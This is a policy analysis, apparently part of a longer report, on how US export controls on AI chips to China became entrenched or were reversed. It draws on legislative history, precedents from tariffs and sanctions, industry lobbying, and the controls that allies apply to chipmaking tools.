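American controls long covered the shipment of chips better than their use. A Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them remotely in, say, Malaysia. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese ultimate parent. The same applies to other countries under an American arms embargo, and to Macau.

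According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" compute means a total processing performance above 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, compared with tens of thousands in a large training cluster. Operators must add together data centres that share work as a single system, so splitting the chips among several buildings does not avoid the requirement. The requirement also applies if an operator changes customers after buying the chips. Data centres that were already selling significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

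The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule makes it harder for chip designers that lack BIS approval to have advanced chips made abroad without a licence.

The rule is legally easy to reverse. BIS filed it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and BIS could amend or withdraw the rule in response. The practical effects may be harder to reverse, because an operator in Singapore that has dropped its Chinese customers, or built separate facilities for them, will have spent money on the new arrangement.

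### Controls that the executive dropped

The Trump administration has already undone several controls, which is the best evidence against the idea that American law locks the rivalry in.

| Control | When BIS imposed it | What the executive did | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and withdrew most of it in November 2026 | The worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, and a licence exception for chip manufacturing |
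| Licences for chip-design software sold to China | May 2025 | Lifted the requirement in July 2025 | Nothing |
| Affiliates rule | September 2025 | Suspended it in November 2025 | The rule itself, on hold |
| Presumption of denial for H200-class chips | October 2022 | Replaced it in January 2026 | Case-by-case review, with conditions |

A US control that stopped Cadence and Synopsys from selling chip design software to Chinese customers without a licence lasted about six weeks. The US government lifted it as part of a trade deal with China, and sales resumed. Lifting it did not require legislative approval.

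The more ambitious affiliates rule treated any company as listed if listed companies owned at least half of it, to stop blacklisted firms from buying through subsidiaries. China responded within two weeks with much wider controls on rare earths, and the United States suspended the rule for a year as part of the truce. If the truce's extension to January 2027 covers the rule, it will stay suspended until then, but BIS has not repealed it. Its future depends on a trade negotiation, regardless of how useful officials think it is.

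The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to repeal, but the government kept the part that extended American control over foreign-made chips to every destination. Officials who withdraw an unpopular system often quietly keep the parts they find useful, so the next rule starts from a slightly stricter position.

Except for the presumption of denial, these controls were also very new when the government gave way. Nobody had reorganised a business around them, and no large group of officials had spent years enforcing them. These cases show that an American president can easily discard a recent rule, but they are weaker evidence about the core 2022 controls on the most advanced chips and chipmaking tools, which the administration has mostly left in place or tightened.

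### Why a statute binds more than a rule

To change a BIS rule, a president needs the cooperation of officials he appointed, but changing a statute takes a majority in the House and, under the Senate's usual procedure, 60 of 100 senators to end debate.

A statute also changes who benefits from deadlock. Suppose the law lets the president approve chip sales and a majority in Congress objects. Congress can pass a ban, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the president needs only 34 senators to keep the sales going. Once a ban has become law, 41 senators can keep it by filibustering a repeal, even if the president and most members of both chambers want it gone.

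The history of American arms sales shows how hard it is for Congress to overturn a president's decision. Since 1976 the president has had to notify Congress before approving large sales, and Congress can pass a joint resolution to stop one. Khawam reports that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions and that none has ever blocked a sale. Khawam still sees some use in the law, because members can raise objections privately and the State Department usually waits until it has dealt with them. But Congress has never stopped a president who was determined to go ahead with a sale.

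Khawam argues that a requirement to notify and consult is a better model for chips than a ban. A ban reflects an assessment of the threat at one moment, and it can survive through inertia after its reasoning no longer holds. A requirement to notify and consult can last for decades because it leaves the outcome of each case open. Khawam acknowledges that consultation works only if the executive treats it as legitimate, which supporters of a ban doubt this administration would do.

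Congress has already limited BIS's power to remove Huawei from the Entity List. Under the defence act for fiscal 2020, even if the committee votes unanimously for removal, the Commerce Department must first certify to Congress that the company has resolved the charges that put it on the list and that other conditions are met.

### The chip provisions in the fiscal 2027 defence bill

The AI OVERWATCH Act would extend this approach to a whole class of chips. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump opened the way for H200 sales. In the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), Mast argued that Congress should oversee sales of advanced AI chips to adversaries as it oversees arms sales. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026.

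The committee's version of the bill sorts chips by computing power. For the H200 and similar chips, the Commerce Department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice before approving a licence for China or another listed adversary, and Congress could try to block it. For more powerful chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell line, the department would have to refuse every application, and the president could not waive the ban. Nvidia had previously designed chips to fall just under the limits, so the bill would also ban any new chip that reached the lower threshold. It would also end existing licences.

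The committee also made the ban hard to loosen. The thresholds would stay fixed for at least 24 months after the administration sent Congress a strategy for beating China in AI. After that, the Commerce Department could change them only with the agreement of other agencies, advance consultation with Congress, and a finding that the change would not harm national security. An official who wanted to relax the ban as part of a safety agreement would have to show that selling China better chips did no harm to national security, not just that the harm was worth accepting in return for inspections or a pause in training.

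The Senate's version is milder. It would put the administration's existing ban on the most advanced chips into law for 18 months, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a press release from Republican senator Jim Banks' office. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that exports would not reduce American supply or let unauthorised parties use the chips remotely. *Tech* (2026), an article Banks' office republished in July, reported that an earlier version set the ban at two years.

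The difference matters beyond the six months. A ban enacted at the end of 2026 would expire in mid-2028, and the decision would return to BIS without a vote. Congress could easily extend the ban through the annual defence bill, but supporters would have to make their case again. Under the House committee's version, anyone who wanted to sell would have to make the case for ending the ban.

Senators also planned to include the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track their AI chips abroad so that the government could detect smuggling, and the MATCH Act, which concerns allied sales of chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act does not ban any sale, and it might even make later cooperation easier. With tracking, Washington could allow some exports and still know where the chips were, and negotiators who wanted to limit compute in both countries would need some way to count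 it.

The bills have support in both parties. Banks worked with the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved versions of all three by wide margins. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, welcomed their inclusion for Americans for Responsible Innovation. Much of the technology industry opposed them, as did David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, who agreed that the AI OVERWATCH Act was an attack on presidential authority.

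None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. The House and Senate armed services committees approved their defence bills in June, the Senate committee by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk. In July, Senate Democrats voted against opening debate because they objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's cost. The chip provisions were still to be added through a package of amendments. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill but the Senate had not, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). This removed a serious obstacle, because his committee oversees export controls. Any bill that has not passed both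 chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Beijing objected early, in July, when a Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the use of the defence bill to target China and warned of damage to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). China has a practical reason to prefer rules to statutes. Trump could offer to suspend the affiliates rule in 2025 because it belonged to the executive, but he could not have offered to suspend an act of Congress. Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act favour it largely for this reason. They want to keep chips out of negotiations, including those a future president might think worthwhile.

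### Satellites, 1999–2014

Congress has tightened export controls by law before. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying Intelsat 708, an American-built communications satellite, crashed just after lift-off. Engineers from American companies helped investigate the crash, and members of Congress feared that their advice would also improve Chinese missiles. In the defence act for fiscal 1999, Congress classed commercial satellites as munitions. From 15 March 1999 the State Department, rather than the Commerce Department, licensed them under the same rules as weapons.

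The law was a response to China, but the munitions rules applied to sales to every country, including allies. A European company that used an American part in its satellite needed American permission to sell or launch it. The French manufacturer Alcatel responded by building satellites without controlled American parts. A Chinese rocket launched one of these, Apstar 6, in 2005. American firms lost business, and Chinese operators could still buy Western satellites.

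How much business the firms lost is disputed. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, said the US share of the world satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. It put the lost revenue at about $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, companies attributed between $1 billion and $2 billion of lost sales to export controls from 2009 to 2012. That is at most $500 million a year, about a quarter of the association's figure.

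The two estimates cover different years and use different methods, so the gap may partly reflect a real change. The market-share figures deserve more suspicion because they start four years before the law took effect, and European manufacturers were improving in the meantime. The collapse of telecoms investment after 2000 also reduced orders for everyone. With perhaps 20 large commercial satellites sold in a typical year, a few contracts can move a country's share by ten points or more. The controls probably cost American firms a good deal, but nobody has cleanly separated their effect from these other factors.

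Reform was slow despite loud complaints from industry. In 2009 Congress asked the Departments of Defense and State to assess the risks of loosening the controls. Their April 2012 report concluded that most commercial communications satellites could safely return to Commerce Department control. A defence act signed in January 2013 gave the president back the power to move them. The new rules came out in May 2014, and the main changes took effect that November, more than 15 years after the original transfer.

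In the 2013 act, Congress repealed the part of the policy that hurt trade with allies but kept the bans on exporting these satellites to China and launching them from there.

The satellite case suggests that a policy can become locked in without beneficiaries defending it. Few American firms made money from the 1999 law, and many lost money. The law survived mainly because members of Congress saw little advantage in voting to relax a control associated with Chinese missiles. A statutory ban on selling AI chips to China would have more supporters than the satellite law had, since American AI developers compete with the Chinese firms that would buy the chips.

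### Jackson–Vanik, 1974–2012

The Jackson–Vanik amendment lasted much longer. In 1972 the Soviet Union imposed a heavy emigration tax on educated people, and it fell mostly on Jews. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to the Trade Act of 1974 that denied normal tariff rates to communist countries that restricted emigration. President Gerald Ford signed the act in January 1975, and the Soviet government cancelled its trade agreement with the United States within days.

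The amendment's influence on emigration is hard to detect. About 35,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1973 and about 13,000 in 1975, the first year of the new law. The number rose to 51,000 in 1979, fell below 1,000 in 1986 and reached around 200,000 in 1990. The law stayed the same from 1975 on, while emigration rose and fell with US–Soviet relations. The law's defenders argue that Soviet leaders let more people go in the late 1970s and late 1980s partly because they hoped to win normal trade terms.

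By the end of 1991 the Soviet parliament had passed a law allowing freer emigration and the Soviet Union had dissolved. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, which tied normal trade relations to freedom of emigration, still applied to Russia for another 21 years. It allowed the president to waive it a year at a time, and from 1992 Russian goods entered the United States at normal tariff rates. In 1994 President Bill Clinton formally found that Russia complied with the emigration requirement. But only Congress could remove Russia from the law altogether, and members were reluctant to do so because of other grievances, including a dispute over American poultry exports.

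The waiver limited the law's economic damage, which helped the law last. Once it stopped hurting American businesses, few people had a reason to work for its repeal. That changed in August 2012, when Russia joined the World Trade Organization. Members must normally give each other unconditional access to their lowest standard tariffs, and the United States could not do this while Jackson–Vanik applied. American exporters therefore risked missing out on the tariff cuts that Russia had just promised to other members.

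Congress acted within four months, by votes of 365 to 43 in the House and 92 to 4 in the Senate, and President Barack Obama signed the repeal on 14 December 2012. But the same act imposed visa bans and asset freezes on Russians implicated in the death of Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who had died in a Moscow jail after accusing officials of fraud. Two weeks later, Russia banned Americans from adopting Russian children. The repeal changed tariff law but did not improve the relationship. In 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Congress suspended normal trade relations with Russia again.

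The House committee's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act has no waiver for the most powerful chips, so a future president could not ease its restrictions as presidents eased Jackson–Vanik. If that president negotiated a verified limit on training with Beijing and offered Blackwell chips in return, the agreement would need votes from legislators who had other complaints about China. Those legislators might ask for something like the Magnitsky sanctions in exchange. Beijing would have to decide whether to accept inspectors before it knew whether Congress would allow the chip sales.

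## How industries come to depend on the rivalry

The Jackson–Vanik amendment outlived its purpose even though hardly anyone profited from it. Particular firms do profit from export controls, tariffs and defence contracts, so they have a reason to defend them. But Nvidia, the world's richest chip company, has lobbied hard to loosen the chip controls, so businesses are not all pressing for the same American policy towards China.

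### Why winners fight harder than losers

Suppose a tariff earns ten firms $10 million each per year and costs 100 million households $2 each. Together, the households lose twice as much as the firms gain. Each firm will still spend a few million dollars on lobbyists, while no household will give up an afternoon to save $2, especially since it would save the $2 anyway if other people campaigned.

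*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) also shows that, even without lobbying, people can vote down a reform that would benefit most of them if some cannot tell beforehand whether they will gain.

Suppose 100 people vote on a reform. Forty-nine of them know they will gain 1. Of the other 51, 10 will gain 1 and 41 will lose 1, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 51 therefore expects to lose 31/51, or about 0.6, and votes no. The reform fails by 51 votes to 49. If a government imposed it anyway, 59 people would gain, and they would outvote the other 41 to keep it.

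Everyone in this example is rational and knows that 59 people would gain, and nobody is averse to risk. Unlike Dixit's model of the firm, the example does not need sunk costs. Uncertainty can also lead people to adopt a reform that most of them come to dislike, but they can repeal it once they learn its effects. A rejected reform tends to stay rejected because nobody learns what its effects would have been.

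Fernandez and Rodrik wanted to explain why business groups in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed opening their countries to trade. Authoritarian governments opened them anyway, and business became the strongest defender of the new policy.

A move towards cooperation on AI would face a similar problem. Firms know if their contracts depend on the rivalry, but hardly anyone can say which firms would prosper if it eased. Even Nvidia, which appeared to gain from the H200 decision, had sold none of the chips to China by mid-May 2026, according to Brookings. The model describes majority voting, though, so it probably fits Congress better than a president, who does not put China policy to a vote of companies.

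*Resistance to Reform* (2004), a reply under the same title by the economist Antonio Ciccone, adds that a reform draws people into the activities it rewards. They will then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it at the start had they known the outcome. Export controls can work the same way. A company that has built a business on detecting chip smuggling has a stake in controls that it may not have cared about in 2022.

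### Who gains and loses from the chip controls

Chip designers lose the most. In April 2025 the US government blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia told investors the next month that the block had cost it $4.5 billion in unsellable stock and purchase commitments, and that it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales the next quarter. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person and that the administration reversed the decision in July. Rhodium Group wrote at the time that Nvidia had gone from the main target of US controls to their "chief influencer".

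Trump also demanded a share of the revenue, 15% for the H20 and later 25% for the H200. Large sales would have given the government a financial reason to keep allowing them. But after Commerce Secretary Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, Chinese officials told firms not to buy.

Companies' public positions have both shaped the politics and followed it. Phenomenal World notes that when the administration asked for advice on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company suggested selling China leading AI hardware. By September, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, was saying that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but that American firms must not miss the chance to spread their technology abroad.

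The toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA each made more than a third of their sales in China in fiscal 2024. Applied Materials estimated that the affiliates rule would cost it $600 million in fiscal 2026. American toolmakers have often responded to controls by asking Washington to get Japan and the Netherlands to impose the same limits on their competitors, rather than by asking for repeal. This makes commercial sense, but a firm hurt by a control can therefore end up lobbying to extend it to other countries.

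Cloud companies have conflicting interests. They use the same chips as Chinese firms and cannot buy enough of them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that about three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States and argues that the 250,000 H200s Nvidia had made for China probably used manufacturing capacity that could have served American customers. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling to China. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill.

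But cloud companies could also profit from Chinese customers. In the looser of Rhodium Group's two scenarios, Chinese developers rent their foreign compute from large American cloud firms instead of from companies such as Megaspeed. So a cloud company can oppose selling chips to China and favour renting them to Chinese developers without contradicting itself.

Defence technology firms depend on the rivalry more than on any particular control. They would lose little if Nvidia could sell better chips to China. A lasting improvement in relations would weaken the case for some of what they sell, although the Army would still need software. In August 2025 the US Army signed an agreement with Palantir, a data-analysis company, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Phenomenal World describes the Hill & Valley Forum, which brings together technology companies and defence officials, as one of the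 main sites of influence in Washington. The forum's founder, Jacob Helberg, later took a senior post in the State Department.

### Slowing China in order to slow down

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most prominent AI developer in favour of tight controls. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up.

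The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has tied this position to safety. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, he accepted the common objection that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it. He proposed using export controls to build a lead, then using part of it to work on safety. With a two-year lead, American companies could perhaps spend six months making their models safe and still be 18 months ahead. Amodei said the plan might prove futile.

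If the United States led China by only four months, a six-month slowdown would put it two months behind. By this reasoning, anyone who wants American companies to slow down should want tighter controls on China first.

Amodei's reasoning is weak in assuming that China's speed does not depend on America's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If each month of American delay slowed China by half a month, a six-month slowdown would shrink the American lead by only three months, so a four-month lead would become a one-month lead. Nobody knows the true fraction, but any fraction above zero means that the United States could slow down with a smaller lead, and so with looser controls, than Amodei's reasoning implies.

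*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the last step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei still calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

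*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry treated the September essay as evidence that the United States seeks "technological hegemony", although Amodei holds no government office. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted both cooperation with China and a wider American lead over it. The two aims are compatible if Washington would give up the controls in return for verified limits on both sides. They are much harder to reconcile if Washington would keep the controls whatever China agreed to. Washington has not yet had to choose between these courses, because China has not offered such limits.

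Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) similarly complained that the company proposing to slow the race was winning it and preparing to go public. But Anthropic has also turned away some customers, and according to Chhabra it refuses to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Since safety and profit would both lead Anthropic to support chip controls, it is hard to tell from its lobbying which matters more to the company. For lock-in, its motive matters less than the fact that one of the best-funded advocates of slowing AI down also wants to keep the controls.

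### The race as an argument against regulation

The rivalry gives many companies that neither sell chips nor worry about Chinese competitors an argument against rules at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Google wrote in its own submission that month that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

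In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was necessary to stay ahead of China. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That August, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. It promised to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI, and it has campaigned against state regulation.

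Industry groups can use the rivalry to argue for very different policies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) cites adversaries' progress to support a trial of data centres in orbit. It also cites strategic competition to support a bank that finances American exports.

Abiri thinks the argument fails on its own terms. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so dropping safeguards to move faster would give only a brief lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would make too little difference to decide the race, and might even help. Someone who expects AI to start building its successors soon could reply that a brief lead at the right moment is what matters, but that person also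 has more reason than most to want the safeguards.

A company that cites the race to oppose regulation could go back to arguing that regulation eliminates jobs, so it does not depend on the rivalry for its survival. It would still have a reason to oppose the more ambitious forms of cooperation. A binding agreement with China on testing or training would require American law to impose the same limits on American companies, and it would remove their best argument against those limits.

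### What the Megaspeed affair changed

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after reports of a relationship with a former head of Megaspeed, the Singapore firm under investigation. Nvidia says it had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department had earlier paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the four departments that wanted the firm listed had to wait because, in Bessent's words, "commerce has the pen". Commerce denies a report that Bessent confronted Lutnick at the White House over the delay.

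BIS filed its rule on overseas data centres four days after Huang resigned, and Commerce listed Megaspeed on 23 November, the day Nvidia's board reinstated him. Nvidia had plausibly been holding back the listing, which other departments already supported, until its influence collapsed. That explanation is less convincing for the rule. Officials are unlikely to have drafted such complicated regulations in four days, and the Treasury and the National Security Council, which directed the work, had their own reasons for wanting it. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

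The affair also did not spread to diplomacy. American officials said before the Shenzhen summit that Trump had no plans to raise it with Xi (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). With Huang back in charge, Nvidia may recover some of its influence. Trump had said a return "isn't a bad idea" (Combs, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*). If BIS loosens the data centre rule after the comment period ends in January, that will be some evidence that Nvidia has regained influence.

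### The 2018 tariffs on China

Chip controls are too recent to show how businesses adapt to a policy over many years, but tariffs have a longer record. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative, the president's trade negotiator, respond to unfair foreign practices. In March 2018 the Trade Representative's office found that China was pressing American firms to hand over technology, and Trump imposed tariffs in stages.

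| Start | Annual imports covered | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | $34 billion | 25% |
| August 2018 | $16 billion | 25% |
| September 2018 | $200 billion | 10%, raised to 25% in May 2019 |
| September 2019 | about $120 billion | 15%, cut to 7.5% in February 2020 |

Together these tariffs covered about $370 billion of goods a year at an average rate of roughly 19%. Joe Biden criticised them as a candidate but kept them as president.

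Section 301 tariffs expire after four years unless a representative of a domestic industry that benefits from them asks for them to continue, and one request is enough. Several industries asked in 2022, and the tariffs stayed in place while the Trade Representative conducted a review. Companies and consumers who paid the tariffs could comment during the review but had no power to make them expire.

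The review ended in May 2024. The administration kept all the tariffs and raised them on about $18 billion of imports, roughly 5% of the total. The rate on electric cars went from 25% to 100%, and the rates on solar cells and semiconductors from 25% to 50%.

Amiti, Redding and Weinstein (2019), in *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare*, found that foreign exporters barely cut their prices, so American importers and their customers paid nearly all of the tariffs. Fajgelbaum and colleagues (2020), in *The Return to Protectionism*, estimated that all the tariffs the United States imposed in 2018, including those on steel and washing machines, cost buyers of imports $51 billion a year. American producers gained about $9 billion and the government collected about $34 billion, which left a net annual loss of about $7 billion.

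These numbers fit the theory that concentrated winners prevail politically over scattered losers, but they also show that the biggest winner was the government. A president who repeals a tariff must replace the lost revenue. The chip controls raise no such revenue. If anything, Trump's proposed share of H200 sales would have given the government a financial reason to loosen them.

Industry pressure does not seem to fully explain the tariffs either. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck, Dorn and Hanson, 2024) found that the tariffs did not noticeably raise employment in the industries they protected, while Chinese and other retaliation reduced employment, mostly in farming. Yet people in the protected areas became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020, so politicians could gain from the tariffs even where workers did not. Biden's trade representative, Katherine Tai, also defended the tariffs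 as leverage over Beijing. Tariffs used as leverage are hard to remove without a concession in return, and the Chinese government had little reason to make one when it could see that the costs fell mainly on Americans.

The tariffs changed trade. China's share of American goods imports fell from about 22% in 2017 to about 13% in 2024, although some of the replacement goods came from factories in Vietnam or Mexico that used Chinese parts. The effect that most resembles lock-in is that importers who have paid to find new suppliers would gain less from repeal now than in 2019, and the new suppliers would lose from it.

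### The chicken tax

In 1962 the European Economic Community raised its charges on imported poultry, and sales of American chicken to West Germany fell sharply. After talks failed, President Lyndon Johnson retaliated with a 25% duty on potato starch, dextrin, brandy and light trucks from January 1964. The truck duty was aimed at Volkswagen's vans. The United States eventually dropped the higher rates on the other three products, but the truck duty was still in force more than sixty years later. The ordinary tariff on a passenger car is 2.5%, so for decades the duty on an imported $20,000 van has been $5,000 if customs officers class it as a truck and $500 if they class it as a car.

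No powerful domestic industry defended the duties on starch and brandy, but American carmakers came to earn much of their profit from pickup trucks, where they faced little foreign competition. Nissan and Toyota responded to the truck duty by building pickups in the United States, so they had less reason to fight it.

The US tariff on imported light trucks protected Ford from foreign competition, but Ford also avoided paying it. The company imported small vans from Turkey with rear seats, so that they counted as passenger vehicles, and removed the seats after they arrived. In 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims.

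The duty has also survived trade agreements. A 2012 agreement with South Korea would have ended it for Korean trucks by 2021. In 2018 the Trump administration renegotiated the date to 2041, although no Korean company was then selling pickups in the United States. By then the quarrel over chicken was irrelevant, and the duty remained because an industry had developed under its protection, a clear example of hysteresis. The chicken tax was only a tariff, though, and nobody saw imported vans as a threat to national security, so the carmakers did not have to compete with security officials for influence.

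### How far industry explains the American posture

Industry did not start the technology contest, and fear of China in the national security agencies and Congress explains its broad direction better than lobbying does. BIS imposed the 2022 controls over Nvidia's objections, when Anthropic was a year-old company with little political weight. Nvidia has the richest lobby but has not generally won. It got permission to sell the H20 and the H200, and it may have delayed action against Megaspeed, but its best chips remain off limits to China and the rules on overseas data centres are tighter than before. Companies have had most influence over timing and over chips somewhat below the best.

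That balance could shift as more firms adapt. The chicken tax suggests that in a decade or two American firms might defend the controls for reasons unrelated to AI. For now, the effect of business pressure depends on what kind of cooperation a government proposes. The entries below are rough judgements based on each group's commercial position.

| Group | Freer chip trade with China | A verified pause in training |
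|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Gain sales, if Beijing lets firms buy | Lose orders in both countries |
| Chip-tool makers | Gain only if tools are included | Lose orders as chip demand slows |
| Cloud firms | Compete with Chinese buyers for chips | Lose some demand, but have spare chips for other uses |
| Leading AI developers | Face stronger Chinese competitors | Give up growth, but keep their rank |
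| Defence technology firms | Little change | Little change unless wider relations improve |

Nvidia would probably support a president who wanted to reopen the chip trade and oppose one who wanted both countries to stop training larger models. Leading AI developers might accept a pause that preserved their lead but oppose any chip sales that eroded it. A president looking for business support would need a different coalition for each step, and might lose the first coalition by taking the second step. An incident line harms none of these firms, which may be one reason Washington and Beijing could agree on it.

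## How allies hold a posture in place or loosen it

American companies make only some of the equipment a chip factory needs, so the export controls on China also depend on the Netherlands, Japan and other allies. Those governments can make the American posture harder or easier to abandon. If Washington persuades an ally to give up sales to China and then changes its mind, the ally may refuse the next request. An ally that still wants the sales has a reason to keep its own rules loose, and loose rules weaken the controls even if American policy stays the same.

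### The price of letting an ally down

Suppose that following American controls costs an ally 2 units a year in lost sales. The ally gains security worth 3 units a year, but only if the United States keeps its own controls, because otherwise China buys the goods from American firms. If the ally sees an 80% chance that the United States will keep them, it expects a benefit of 2.4 and joins. If one American reversal lowers its estimate to 60%, it expects 1.8 and refuses. So Washington may lose its next coalition even if the reversal was sensible, and officials who foresee this have a reason to keep a control they doubt.

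Political scientists disagree about how much governments learn from each other's records. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argued that leaders in military crises judged threats by their opponent's current power and interests and paid little attention to its past behaviour. If allies think the same way about trade, one reversal should do little harm. But a government deciding whether its companies should give up a large customer for years has more time to study the record than a leader in a crisis.

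The damage also depends on how Washington loosens a control. When Trump opened the way for H200 sales in December 2025, an American firm stood to gain but Dutch and Japanese toolmakers did not. Four months later, members of Congress introduced a bill that would take more Chinese business away from those toolmakers. If the United States instead relaxed its tool controls jointly with the Netherlands and Japan, their companies would gain sales too, though Japan might still object on security grounds.

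### The Dutch and Japanese controls

ASML has never shipped its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. The Dutch government let the firm's licence to export one expire in 2019 after American lobbying. Most of the argument since then has been about an older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography.

The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, shine light through a thin film of water to print finer lines. They cannot print the smallest features of a 7-nanometre chip in one pass, but a factory can reach that size by printing a layer in several passes if the machine aligns the passes almost perfectly. Regulators use the alignment error, called overlay, to decide which machines to control.

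In October 2022 the United States unilaterally barred American firms from supplying or servicing advanced Chinese chip factories. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls, argues that they forced Japan and the Netherlands into the contest. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it.

From 23 July 2023, Japan required individual licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including tools for cleaning, etching and depositing thin films. The rule does not name China, but China is not among the 42 trusted destinations that get a simpler procedure. The Dutch rule followed on 1 September and covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, which meant ASML's NXT:2000i and later models.

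That October, BIS extended American control to two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, when they were going to advanced Chinese factories. It claimed authority over them because they contained American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government took back the decision by requiring its own licence for both models, so ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington. The change did not make the machines easier for Chinese factories to buy.

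For a while, Washington let Japan and the Netherlands rely on their own export controls. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted both countries. The Dutch added some measuring and inspection equipment to their controls in April 2025.

The largest remaining gap is maintenance. Dutch and Japanese firms may still service tools in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while American firms may not, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Toolmakers keep staff at the factories full time to calibrate machines and replace parts. Some experts told ChinaTalk that all the tools would stop working within a year without this help. ChinaTalk doubts this because most of the engineers are Chinese and would stay if their employers left, and Chinese suppliers can make some of the parts. Lithography machines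 would be the hardest to keep running.

### Sales rose after the controls

The controls did not immediately cost the toolmakers money. China's share of ASML's revenue more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of ASML's revenue | 14% | 26% | 36% | nearly a third | about 20% |

China's share of sales at Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, rose from about 24% in the year to March 2023 to about 44% the following year.

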